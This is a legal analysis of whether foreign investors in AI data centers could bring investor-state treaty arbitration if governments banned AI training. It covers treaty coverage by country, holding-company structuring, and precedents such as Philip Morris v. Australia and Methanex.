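# Investor-State Arbitration by Foreign Investors in AI Data Centers After a Training Ban

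## What is investor-state arbitration, and how could a training ban harm a foreign investor?

In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor brings a claim against a government before an international tribunal instead of in that country's own courts. This right usually comes from a bilateral investment treaty (BIT), in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. The host state is the country where the investment is located, and the home state is the country of the investor's nationality. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a client note from a law firm that argues such cases, cites this figure.

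Mining, energy and infrastructure companies have used these treaties for decades. AI data centers now resemble their projects in being expensive, impossible to move, and dependent on permits and power. In 2025 they accounted for more than a fifth of the world's greenfield investment (money that companies put into new facilities), according to UNCTAD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026). A training ban would make it illegal to train AI models above a set level of computing power or capability, depriving some of these data centers of their main purpose. Their foreign owners might then seek compensation under a treaty.

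No government had a training ban in force on 6 December 2026, so any prediction of the claims one might produce has to be based on other industries. The two closest precedents are Germany's closure of its nuclear plants and the Dutch ban on burning coal for electricity.

### How a claim proceeds

A claim requires a treaty in force between the investor's home state and the host state, and the treaty must contain the host state's consent to arbitration. That consent is a standing offer, often made decades ago, to every investor the treaty covers. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim, so it can sue the government without ever having signed a contract with it. Some treaties send the investor to the local courts first, some make it choose permanently between court and arbitration, and some set a time limit. The whole case often depends on whether a Gulf, Japanese or European owner has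 a usable treaty with the United States or its allies.

The investor then sends the government a written notice of the dispute, which normally opens a period for negotiation. Some disputes go no further. In December 2019, Uber sent Colombia a notice over an order against its ride-hailing business. A Colombian appeals court revoked the order a few months later, and no arbitration followed (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, 2026). It is not known whether the notice influenced the court.

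If talks fail, the investor files for arbitration, often at ICSID, the World Bank body that administers many of these cases. The two sides appoint the arbitrators, usually three. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, whether the state broke the treaty, and what the investor lost. Tribunals usually award money and do not normally order a state to repeal a law or reissue a permit. A host state could therefore keep a training ban in force even if it lost every case over it, but it would have to pay the awards.

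ICSID registered 63 new cases in 2025, and BITs were the basis for 58% of disputes, according to Freshfields' *Navigating Investor-State Dispute Trends* (2026). The law firm DWF reports that in ICSID's 2026 fiscal year 70% of awards gave no damages, up from 51% a year earlier, while 37% of cases ended in settlement or discontinuance. Figures that change this much in a year are a poor guide to the odds of any single claim, but they do show that many claimants recover nothing.

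### What the host state promises

Quinn Emanuel lists six protections that BITs typically contain:

- Expropriation: the state may not take an investment without compensation, whether by seizing it or by destroying substantially all its value (indirect expropriation).
- Fair and equitable treatment (FET): the state may not act arbitrarily, unfairly or disproportionately, and tribunals often hold it to expectations that it created itself.
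- Full protection and security: the state must not harm the investment and must take reasonable steps to stop others from harming it.
- National treatment: the state must treat the foreign investor no worse than a domestic one in like circumstances.
- Most-favored-nation treatment: the state must treat the investor no worse than investors from any third country.
- Free transfer: the investor may move its money into and out of the country.

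Some treaties add an umbrella clause, under which a state that breaks certain contractual commitments to an investor also breaks the treaty. An investor challenging a training ban would probably rely mainly on expropriation and FET. National treatment would also be relevant if the ban had exceptions.

### Who counts as an investor, and what counts as an investment

An investor is a person or company with the nationality of the home state. A company's nationality often depends on where it is incorporated, though some treaties also require real business activity there. Many large owners hold their shares through a chain of subsidiaries, and a subsidiary in the right country may be covered by a treaty that doesn't cover its parent. White & Case's *Server wars*, a law-firm note from 2025, says investors can generally arrange their holdings to gain treaty protection in almost any jurisdiction.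 They have to do this early, because a tribunal may throw out a claim if the owner moved its shares into a treaty country after it could see the dispute coming.

As for the investment, the 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda is a fair specimen of a broad definition. It covers "every asset that an investor owns or controls, directly or indirectly", provided the asset has the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit or an assumption of risk. Its list of examples takes in most of the interests that people hold in a data center:

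- shares in the company that owns the site
- loans and bonds
- construction and management contracts
- licences and permits
- leases and mortgages

ICSID tribunals also commonly apply the Salini test, named after a 2001 decision in a case against Morocco. The test requires an investment to involve a contribution of money or assets, a certain duration, some risk, and a contribution to the host state's economy. Tribunals outside ICSID tend to drop the last requirement.

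A data center should qualify under most BITs, as Lightfoot and colleagues conclude for those that technology companies build or lease abroad. Suhadolnik, Jardine and colleagues (2025), in *Information and Communication*, treat the question as open, but they group data centers with data and other digital assets, and the difficulties they discuss concern intangible property and whether it has a location. Because a data center is a building in a fixed place, their doubt applies more strongly to the model weights or training data on its servers than to the site.

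Debt is less certain to be covered. Quinn Emanuel warns that some treaties exclude short-term commercial claims or debt below a certain maturity, and that losing money is not enough to have a claim. Each lender, fund and holding company must own a covered asset in its own right and have the right nationality. The party that bears the loss may therefore have no treaty to claim under, even if another party that lost little does.

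### Three forms of ban and who would bear the loss

Eftekhar, a legal adviser at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, lists two separate measures that could lead to treaty disputes: limits on AI training and the closure of data centers on environmental grounds. The damage a training ban did to a data center's owner would depend heavily on what the ban still allowed.

The mildest form of training ban caps new training runs but still allows inference (running finished models for users), so the buildings, chips and grid connection can still be used lawfully. The owner loses the difference between what the site would have earned from training and what it can earn from inference, plus the cost of conversion. That difference could be small where demand for inference is strong, but it could be large for a remote site with cheap power, which may be better suited to training than to serving customers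 who want fast answers.

A full shutdown of training sites goes much further. A government might choose it because inspectors cannot easily tell a large training run from heavy inference on the same chips. The owner would be left with land, a grid connection and used hardware, and would be trying to sell them at the same time as the owners of every other closed site.

Governments could also ban training in general but exempt a joint project that several of them run together. A site that hosts the project might do as well as before, with governments as its customers. A neighboring site that wasn't chosen would face a cap or a closure order while its competitor continued to train. The neighboring site's foreign owner could argue that this is discrimination, which would be hard to argue against a uniform ban. The argument would be stronger if the chosen sites all had domestic owners.

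Contracts then spread the loss. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* describes how a specialist developer may own the site and lease capacity to a technology company. A separate company may own the chips. The table projects where the loss would fall if no contract shifted it.

| Who | Cap, inference legal | Full shutdown | Joint project exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lower income, conversion costs | Nearly all income; keeps resale value | Little if chosen; otherwise as under a cap or shutdown |
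| Landlord | Little while the tenant pays | Rent, once the tenant leaves or fails | Depends on whether the tenant's site is chosen |
| Chip owner | Lower rental prices if many sites convert | Must move or sell chips in a crowded market | May find a buyer in the joint project |
| Lender | None unless income no longer covers the debt | Default, with weaker collateral | Depends on the borrower's site |
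| Power supplier | Some demand, perhaps less steady | Its customer | Depends on the customer's site |

The lease affects how much a data center's foreign owner loses under a training ban, so the owners of two identical buildings could have claims of very different sizes. If an AI company has promised to pay rent for fifteen years whether or not it can train models, the company bears the loss, and the owner has little to claim as long as the company stays solvent. If the lease lets the company leave when the law changes, the owner bears the loss and could have a very large claim.

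### The example of Sites A and B and Plant C

Two imaginary data centers and an imaginary power plant illustrate the differences between these cases. All figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

Sites A and B are 500 MW data centers that cost $20 billion each. A foreign fund owns 40% of each, so it has $8 billion in each site. Site A can switch to inference, but Site B must close because its developer built it only for training. Plant C is a foreign-owned $1 billion gas plant that sells all its power to Site B.

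At Site A, the fund bears 40% of any loss in value from the switch to inference. If the site's value fell by a tenth, the fund would lose $800 million, but the site would still operate and earn money. At Site B, the fund could lose close to its full $8 billion, less its share of what the land, grid connection and chips would sell for. The same ban could therefore give the same investor two quite different claims, and the difference matters for whether a tribunal would find an expropriation.

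The ban harms Plant C only indirectly. It does not mention gas plants, so Plant C could lawfully keep generating, but the plant has lost its only customer. Its owner would look first to the power contract with Site B, and then to a buyer on the grid if the plant has a connection. Plant C's one advantage is that it is an energy investment, so the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement on such investments, may apply.

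The $8 billion figure for the stakes is based on shareholders paying the full cost, but real data centers carry a lot of debt. If lenders had supplied $12 billion of Site B's cost, the shareholders would have put in $8 billion, and the fund's 40% would come to $3.2 billion. The lenders would have their $12 billion exposed, and some of them might be able to bring claims under treaties of their own.

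### Restrictions that states have already imposed

Governments have restricted data centers for years because of concerns about electricity, water and land, not the dangers of AI. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid in the Dublin region. Quinn Emanuel describes that moratorium as effectively lifted in December 2025, but a new data center must now have on-site generation or batteries to match the power it can draw from the grid, and must reach 80% renewable supply over six years. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 and began easing the pause in phases in 2022, but it still approves few.

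In the United States the restrictions are mostly local. Quinn Emanuel counted more than fifty moratoria enacted by local governments by June 2026, and bills for wider ones in at least eleven state legislatures. In September DCD, a trade publication, reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new applications. A host state is generally responsible under international law for what its counties and cities do, so a foreign investor can base a claim against the national government on a local measure.

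Estimates of the money involved are rough. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm STL Partners of about $42 billion in disrupted investment in Europe and $77 billion in the United States. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of $156 billion blocked or stalled in the United States in 2025 alone. Both sources combine delays with cancellations. Protesters, rather than governments, caused much of the disruption, and no treaty requires a state to compensate investors for protests as such.

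Whether a government orders a halt to construction or only requests one can affect an investor's claim, and reports on Thailand differ on which happened. Gao (2026), in *Thailand pauses 49 data center projects*, wrote in September that the country had suspended construction on the projects. EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects*, from November, says officials asked developers to consider a voluntary pause. Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* also describes a request to suspend work until new legislation is ready. An order to stop is plainly an act of the state, but a developer that agreed to a request would have a harder time blaming the government for its losses.

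Most of these measures stop projects before the owner has invested much money in them, but a training ban would also affect sites that are already running. A case in Chile is somewhat closer to a ban because it involved permits already granted, though for a project rather than a working site. According to WilmerHale, environmental concerns led to the partial revocation of the permits and forced a significant redesign. Even a pause on new projects can cost a state money if it has already made a commitment. Ontario imposed a moratorium on offshore wind although one developer, Windstream, held a contract to sell power at a fixed tariff. The tribunal found that the government had done little to resolve the scientific uncertainty it cited and had left the company in limbo, and Canada had to pay C$25.2 million.

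### Has anyone filed a treaty claim over a data center?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known investor-state arbitration over a data center. Lightfoot and colleagues searched UNCTAD's case database and a commercial one for technology disputes and added cases by hand. Their list, compiled early in 2026, ranges from taxi meters to cryptocurrency but includes no dispute over a data center. WilmerHale names none either. White & Case cites three data center arbitrations, but all are commercial disputes between private parties. This is decent evidence but not proof, because many proceedings are confidential and a notice of dispute can stay private for months.

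Law firms have nonetheless been predicting such claims since 2025. They may well be right, but they have a business interest in the prediction. White & Case, Quinn Emanuel and WilmerHale sell advice on how to structure investments for treaty protection and represent clients when disputes arise. Two of the Lightfoot study's three authors work at Cooley, another such firm. The study also accepts that tribunals may let states limit or prohibit a disruptive technology that threatens national security or citizens' lives, and this concession is more credible because it runs against their business interest.

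The firms are mostly thinking of permits, grid access and withdrawn tax breaks. The closest pending case to a ban on a technology itself is Huawei's claim against Sweden, which excluded the Chinese company's equipment from its 5G networks on security grounds. Huawei is reportedly asking for more than $625 million.

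## Can Gulf, Japanese or European investors sue the United States under a treaty?

Most Gulf, Japanese and European investors cannot sue the United States under a treaty. No treaty in force lets investors from the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Japan or western Europe take it to arbitration, and these countries are home to the biggest Gulf and Japanese investors in American AI infrastructure. Bahrain, Oman and nine EU members in central and eastern Europe do have such treaties. An investor from elsewhere would need a holding company that does real business in a treaty country and was set up before a training ban was foreseeable.

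### Who has money at stake

Announcements about data centers often add together the money investors have spent and the money they have only promised. An investor that has only promised money has little to lose from a ban.

The largest completed deal is the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, a Texas developer. MGX, a technology investor backed by the Abu Dhabi government, bought it in July 2026 with BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the AI Infrastructure Partnership consortium. Dina (2026), in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*, counts 51 campuses in the United States and South America, with more than 6.4 gigawatts of live or planned capacity. Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*, explains that the $40 billion price is an enterprise value. It therefore includes Aligned's debt, so the buyers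 would have put in less than that of their own money. They have also promised $5 billion for expansion.

MGX's part of the purchase is hard to work out because it bought in directly and is also an investor in the AI Infrastructure Partnership (Warner, 2026, *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific*). Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026) reports that MGX has also raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors and is putting the money into OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centers.

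Kuwait's state fund is an anchor investor in Helix Digital Infrastructure, which the private equity firm KKR launched in June 2026 with the chipmaker Nvidia and the power company Vistra. TradeArabia's *Kuwait fund joins NVIDIA, KKR and Vistra* (2026) describes Helix's funding of over $10 billion as long-term capital commitments, so the figure is an amount that several investors have pledged between them. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that Qatar's state fund joined that round. The fund therefore owns part of an AI developer, which a training ban could also hurt, but its claim would be for shares in a technology company rather than for a building.

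The Japanese group SoftBank has larger plans but has built much less. Its subsidiary SB Energy is developing a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which OpenAI has leased (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). SB Energy filed for an IPO in September 2026. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* (2026) reports that the filing lists a $439 billion backlog, nearly all of it from data centers, but that the company has no data center in operation. The Ohio campus will not open before 2028. According to figures reproduced by Renaissance Capital, 0.8 of the 8.8 gigawatts in the company's portfolio is under construction, and work on the rest has not begun.

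Investment in SB Energy is far smaller than its backlog. Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $1.8 billion for data centers from SoftBank, OpenAI and the investment firm Ares in the year to May 2026. According to OpenAI, SoftBank contributed $500 million to one of those rounds. Both sums are small compared with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, the data center program that the partners announced at the White House in January 2025.

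SoftBank has also spent heavily on power equipment for its American sites and has already lost some of that money without any ban. In November 2026 it recorded a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) after changing its plans. Most of the loss was advance payments it could not recover, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment*. If a training ban followed, a tribunal would have to separate losses like these from those the ban caused.

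European stakes are spread over many operators, so they are harder to add up. The Swedish investment firm EQT bought EdgeConneX, a Virginia data center company, in 2020. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing capacity from a site in New Jersey.

### Which countries have a treaty

UNCTAD's *United States of America*, a list of the country's investment agreements, showed 39 BITs in force in March 2026. *Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Jaffe, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a guide by lawyers at the firm Pillsbury, lists the same 39. Nearly all are with developing or formerly communist countries. The United States wanted these treaties mainly to protect American companies abroad, and had less reason to seek them with rich countries whose courts it trusted. Investors from those countries therefore have no BIT to use against the United States.

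| Home state | Main agreement with the United States | Can its investors arbitrate? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, Qatar, Kuwait | Trade and investment framework agreements, not in force | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Trade and investment framework agreement, in force | No |
| Bahrain | BIT, in force since 2001 | Yes |
| Oman | Free trade agreement with an investment chapter, in force since 2009 | Yes |
| Japan | Friendship and commerce treaty of 1953 | No |
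| Western Europe | Older commercial treaties with many countries | No |
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | BITs, in force | Yes |
| Korea, Singapore | Free trade agreements with investment chapters, in force | Yes |

The US framework agreements with the Gulf states set up councils where officials discuss trade. They can easily be mistaken for investment treaties, but they contain no offer to arbitrate with investors. A free trade agreement with an investment chapter is more likely to contain one, but the text still needs checking, because the US agreement with Australia has such a chapter and gives investors no general right to arbitrate.

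Japanese investors nearly gained this right. The United States and Japan signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016, and its investment chapter provided for arbitration, but the United States withdrew before the agreement took effect. The United States has also not joined the Energy Charter Treaty.

A most-favored-nation clause would not fill these gaps, because an investor must already be covered by a treaty that contains one. Even then, according to Jaffe and colleagues, the United States maintains that the clause can import better terms from other treaties only to a limited extent.

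The exceptions in the table matter less than their number suggests, because the investors with the largest stakes come from other countries. The most interesting exception is Oman, whose state fund joined a 2024 funding round for xAI, which builds its own data centers. The fund could probably count its shares as a protected investment, since US free trade agreements generally cover state enterprises and indirect ownership. The Abu Dhabi and Qatari funds that invested in the same round have no such protection.

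### Do the recent trade deals change anything?

The only two agreements from 2025 on UNCTAD's list are trade deals with Malaysia and Cambodia, and neither was in force in March 2026. A new American BIT needs the Senate's consent, so one is unlikely to have come into force unnoticed since then.

None of the large investment promises made in 2025 added a right for investors to sue the United States. The $550 billion memorandum that Japan signed with the United States in September is a political understanding between the two governments. Korea's $350 billion memorandum, signed two months later, is the same kind of understanding, although Korean investors can already bring claims under their free trade agreement with the United States. In an August joint statement, the EU and the United States said European companies were expected to invest another $600 billion by 2028. The UAE announced a plan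 to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.

A foreign buyer may also have gone through CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Jaffe and colleagues include data centers in the critical infrastructure that CFIUS considers. Clearance lets the purchase go ahead but gives the buyer no treaty right if the law later changes.

### Going through a holding company

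An investor not covered by a treaty may be able to sue through a subsidiary in a country that has one with the United States. If a fund in Abu Dhabi owns a Singaporean company that owns the shares in an American data center, the Singaporean company could bring a claim under Singapore's free trade agreement with the United States. A Korean company could do the same under Korea's free trade agreement, and a Polish company under Poland's bilateral investment treaty.

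The company bringing the claim must be foreign and must own or control the investment, directly or indirectly. This excludes many of the companies that investors already use. SoftBank Corp. (2026), for instance, announced a Delaware company called SB Neo to rent out AI computing power in the United States. Because SB Neo is American, it could not bring a treaty claim against its own government. Its Japanese owners are foreign but have no treaty to sue under. Moving the shares to a company in Luxembourg or the Netherlands wouldn't help, because neither country has an investment treaty with the United States that allows arbitration.

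Two investors in the same fund can therefore have different rights. Kuwait's state fund and Singapore's state-owned Temasek have both invested in the AI Infrastructure Partnership. Of the two, only Temasek has a possible treaty claim, and it would still have to show that its interest in the partnership was a protected investment.

State ownership of an investor is probably not a serious obstacle to a claim. Tribunals have accepted claims from state-owned companies that were acting commercially, and buying a share of a data center for profit looks commercial. A fund that bought the share on its government's orders, for diplomatic reasons, would be in a weaker position.

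#### Denial of benefits and real business activity

Most US investment treaties contain a denial of benefits clause. Under the agreements with Korea and Singapore, the United States can refuse protection to a company if investors from a third country own or control it and it has no substantial business activities in the country where it is incorporated. A company with only a registration and a mailbox there would not meet the business activities requirement.

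Pac Rim v. El Salvador shows how the clause works. Pac Rim Cayman, a subsidiary of a Canadian mining company, moved its registration from the Cayman Islands to Nevada in 2007 and then sued El Salvador under a US trade agreement. In 2012 the tribunal found that the company did nothing of substance in the United States and that its activities had hardly changed with the move. It let El Salvador deny the company the treaty's benefits, even though El Salvador had invoked the clause only after the arbitration began. The United States could also wait for a claim before invoking the clause.

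No treaty sets a minimum number of employees. A holding company should have something to show a tribunal, such as an office, staff who manage its investments and a board that makes real decisions, but it does not need a factory. Some Gulf funds may be able to meet this standard. Warner reports that MGX is looking for data center assets in the Asia Pacific. A fund with several investments there might have good business reasons for an office in Singapore, but that office would have to manage the American stake or run another real business.

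#### Abuse of process

Even a company with a real business can lose its case if it acquired the investment too late. Philip Morris lost its claim against Australia for this reason. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011, Philip Morris transferred its Australian business from a Swiss company to one in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. Australia passed the law that November, and the Hong Kong company sued.

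The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 without deciding whether plain packaging broke the treaty. It held that the claim was an abuse of rights because Philip Morris had restructured mainly to gain treaty protection, at a time when there was a reasonable prospect of the dispute. Quinn Emanuel points out that a genuine structure that predates any foreseeable dispute can qualify for protection, even if the treaty influenced the choice of country.

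It's harder to say when a dispute over a training ban would become foreseeable. General warnings about AI are probably not enough, because by that standard almost any new regulation would be foreseeable years in advance. A government's announcement that it intended to ban training would be enough, as the government's announcement was in the Australian case. A bill with serious support, or talks between governments about a joint limit, falls between the two. The closer such a measure came to becoming law, the riskier it would be for an investor to move its shares.

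### A Gulf fund's claim over Site B

Suppose Site B, the imaginary data center that a training ban would close, is in the United States, and the foreign fund with a 40% stake in it is from Abu Dhabi.

If the fund holds its shares directly or through a Delaware company, it has no treaty claim, however large its loss.

If an investor holds its investment through a company in Singapore with no staff, the company has the right nationality, but the United States can deny it the benefits of the treaty. The claim would probably fail before the tribunal considered the ban.

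The fund would be best placed if a Singaporean company that runs a real investment business had owned the shares from the start. This company could file for arbitration, normally within three years of learning of the breach and the loss. It would usually have to give up any claim for damages in American courts over the same ban. It would then have to prove that closing Site B broke the treaty, and the United States could still rely on the treaty's security exception.

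Restructuring too late could defeat the fund's claim. Suppose the fund held its shares through Delaware for three years and transferred them to the same Singaporean company a month after the government announced the ban. Even though the company had staff and a real business, the tribunal would very likely dismiss the claim as an abuse, as the Philip Morris tribunal did. The claim should survive if the fund made the transfer several years before the announcement, when no government was planning a ban.

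Two funds that suffer the same loss from a training ban could thus be in very different legal positions because of decisions their lawyers made years earlier. Public records rarely show the full chain of ownership, so outsiders cannot tell how many Gulf or Japanese investors have already arranged their American stakes this way.

### How has the United States done in past cases?

According to Jaffe and colleagues, the United States had won every investor-state case against it decided by March 2025, and no award against it was publicly known. Most of these cases came from Canadian investors under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), so there is much less evidence about other treaties.

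One of them concerned a product ban. Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient of a gasoline additive that California banned because it polluted drinking water. Methanex claimed about $970 million, but in 2005 the tribunal rejected the whole claim and ordered the company to pay the government's legal costs. The ban affected Methanex less directly than a training ban would affect the owner of Site B, because California banned the additive made by Methanex's customers rather than methanol itself.

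The largest claim was over the Keystone XL oil pipeline. President Biden revoked the pipeline's permit on his first day in office in January 2021, and the Canadian company TC Energy asked for more than $15 billion. A new agreement, the USMCA, had replaced NAFTA in July 2020, but it let investors bring claims over older investments under NAFTA's rules for another three years.

TC Energy argued that the three-year period covered its pipeline because it had invested while NAFTA was in force. The United States replied that the period was only for filing claims about government actions taken before NAFTA ended. In July 2024 the tribunal agreed with the United States and dismissed the case, with one arbitrator dissenting. It did not decide whether revoking the permit had been unfair.

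The American record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for how a training ban would fare. TC Energy lost because of the dates involved, and few investors from other rich countries have had a treaty they could sue under. The record does show that the government defends these cases thoroughly and raises every objection to jurisdiction that it can. It also files submissions in cases against other countries to influence how tribunals read its treaties. Jaffe and colleagues count nearly 100 of these submissions, many of them arguing for narrow readings.

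### What an investor can do without a treaty claim

SoftBank could ask the Japanese government to bring a case on its behalf. The 1953 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between Japan and the United States requires prompt payment of just compensation when either country takes the property of the other's companies. It also lets either government take an unresolved dispute to the International Court of Justice. The United States has similar treaties with several European countries, including Germany and Italy, but appears to have none with the UAE, Qatar or Kuwait. The United States brought such a case, ELSI, against Italy after the mayor of Palermo seized an electronics factory in 1968 from a subsidiary of the American company Raytheon. The court ruled against the United States in 1989, finding that the subsidiary had already been close to bankruptcy and that the seizure was not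 arbitrary under the treaty. SoftBank could not force Tokyo to file a case, would not control it, and would have no automatic right to the money if Japan won. Japan might refuse because it supported the ban or did not want to quarrel with its main military ally.

Investors could instead sue in an American court. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, including property owned by foreigners. A claim for a large sum goes to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears foreign citizens only if their own government allows Americans to sue it in its courts. Site B's American project company could avoid that condition by suing in its own name. If a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, the owner is usually entitled to compensation. Otherwise the courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the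 government's action, and owners often lose. Site B's owner would probably face this harder test, because the land and grid connection would still be worth something. The Supreme Court has also said that owners of movable business property, which would include chips, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. An older case is even closer to a training ban. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and machinery could serve the war effort, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that it owed the mine owners nothing.

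## Which allied countries could be sued over AI data centers?

Investors from the UAE have no treaty to use against the United States, but they can probably sue most of its main allies. The UAE has investment treaties in force with the UK, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have treaties with France, Germany and South Korea but none in force with the UK, Canada or Australia. Japanese investors can sue the UK, Canada, Australia and South Korea, but not France or Germany outside the energy sector. If all these countries adopted the same training ban, some would face many more possible claims than others.

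### Treaty coverage by country

The table's dates for Gulf treaties come from UNCTAD's lists of investment agreements, *United Arab Emirates* and *Saudi Arabia*, and its similar list for Qatar. "Yes" means the treaty lets investors go to arbitration. "Likely" means the treaty is a BIT of a kind that normally allows this, though its text may attach conditions. The table leaves out the Energy Charter Treaty.

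| Host state | Investor from | Treaty | In force since | Can investors arbitrate? | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | UAE | BIT | December 1993 | Likely | – |
| UK | Saudi Arabia, Qatar | None in force | – | No | Qatar's 2009 treaty never took effect |
| UK | Japan | CPTPP | December 2024 | Yes | Security exception |
| UK | EU members | BITs with several central and eastern members | Varies | Likely | None with France or Germany |
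| France | UAE | BIT | January 1995 | Yes | No security exception |
| France | Saudi Arabia, Qatar | BITs | March 2004, July 2000 | Likely | – |
| Germany | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | BITs | July 1999, January 1999, January 1999 | Likely | – |
| France, Germany | Japan | None | – | No | – |
| France, Germany | Other EU members | None usable | – | No | EU law bars these claims |
| Canada | UAE | Investment agreement | May 2026 | Yes | Wide protection for public welfare measures |
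| Canada | Saudi Arabia, Qatar | None | – | No | – |
| Canada | Japan | CPTPP | December 2018 | Yes | Security exception; some investment screening decisions |
| Canada | EU members | BITs with several central and eastern members | Varies | Likely | Investment chapter of the EU-Canada trade agreement not in force |
| Japan | UAE, Saudi Arabia | BITs | August 2020, April 2017 | Likely | – |
| Japan | Qatar, EU members | None | – | No | – |
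| Japan | UK | CPTPP | December 2024 | Yes | Security exception |
| South Korea | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | BITs | June 2004, February 2003, May 1999 | Likely | – |
| South Korea | Japan | BIT | January 2003 | Yes | – |
| South Korea | EU members | BITs with many members | Varies | Often | The oldest may allow only claims between states |
| Australia | UAE | Investment agreement signed in 2024 | See below | Probably not | Australian policy against investor arbitration |
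| Australia | Saudi Arabia, Qatar | None | – | No | – |
| Australia | Japan | CPTPP | December 2018 | Yes | Security exception; some investment screening decisions |
| Australia | UK | Trade agreement and CPTPP | May 2023, December 2024 | No | A side letter excludes it |
| Australia | EU members | BITs with several central and eastern members | Varies | Likely | None with France or Germany |

Some of these treaties are more than thirty years old, but age alone does not end them. UNCTAD still listed the treaty between the UK and the UAE as in force in August 2026. France's and Germany's treaties with Gulf states also remained in force after the EU took over investment policy in 2009. A 2012 EU regulation lets member states keep such treaties until an EU agreement replaces them, and the European Commission's *List of the bilateral investment agreements* (2020) lists those that governments have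 notified.

The largest gap in treaty coverage is in the UK, where Saudi and Qatari investors would need a holding company in a treaty country to bring a claim. A trade agreement between the UK and the Gulf states would close that gap if it took effect and gave investors the right to arbitrate.

### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is the trade agreement that the remaining members of the Trans-Pacific Partnership made after the United States withdrew. It took effect in December 2018 for its first members, including Japan, Canada and Australia. The UK joined in December 2024. France, Germany, South Korea and the Gulf states are not members. The agreement's investment chapter lets an investor from one member take another member to arbitration, normally within three and a half years of learning of the breach and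 the loss.

The UK's accession gave Japanese companies access to investor arbitration against the UK, which the earlier UK-Japan trade agreement did not provide. The Japanese group NTT, for example, runs data centers around London and Frankfurt. If the British and German governments both banned training, NTT might have a claim against the UK, but it would have no comparable treaty to use against Germany.

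Two CPTPP members can exclude investor arbitration between themselves by exchanging side letters, short agreements that change how the treaty applies between them. The UK did this with Australia and with New Zealand, so a British fund that owned an Australian data center could not sue Australia under the CPTPP. The fund could not use the separate trade agreement between the two countries either, because the Australian law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth notes in *Protecting digital infrastructure investments abroad* that it also excludes investor arbitration. Japan appears to have no such side letter with the UK, Canada or Australia.

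British claims against Canada are a little less certain. Crowell & Moring's *Developments in Canadian Investment Treaty Practice* (2026), a law-firm note, describes investors from both countries as having full access to arbitration under the CPTPP. But the UK's accession takes effect with each existing member only after that member ratifies it, and Canada had not ratified it by the end of 2024. An investor would need to check when Canada became bound.

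The CPTPP protects investors less generously than many older treaties. Crowell & Moring explain that it ties fair and equitable treatment to customary international law's minimum standard for the treatment of foreigners. A government does not breach that standard merely by acting against an investor's expectations. Canada and Australia have excluded from arbitration some decisions about whether to admit a foreign investment, but a general training ban would not be such a decision.

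### The new Canadian and Australian agreements with the UAE

Canada and the UAE signed their investment agreement on 20 November 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United Arab Emirates Foreign Investment Promotion and Protection Agreement*. Gulf News' *UAE approves $50 billion investment framework with Canada* reports that the UAE plans to invest up to $50 billion in Canada, in sectors that include AI, energy and mining. In July 2026 the two countries finished negotiating a trade agreement, and a UAE minister quoted in Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE, Canada conclude CEPA negotiations* named data centers among its priorities. The $50 billion is a ceiling on future spending across many industries, so the amount at risk today is probably much smaller.

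Canada and the UAE's *Agreement for the Promotion and Protection of Investments* covers investments that existed when it took effect as well as later ones, but its protections are narrow. A non-discriminatory measure that a state takes in good faith to protect a legitimate objective, such as health or safety, is not an indirect expropriation, even if it affects the owner as severely as an outright seizure would. If Site B, the imaginary data center that must close, were in Canada, its Abu Dhabi owner could lose almost everything and have no expropriation claim unless it showed that the ban was discriminatory, that Canada had acted in bad faith, or that safety was not the real aim.

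The owner could not easily avoid this by invoking better terms from another Canadian treaty, because the most-favored-nation clause excludes other treaties' terms unless Canada has taken some measure under them. According to Crowell & Moring, hearings are also public by default, claimants must disclose any outside funder, and a tribunal can dismiss a meritless claim early.

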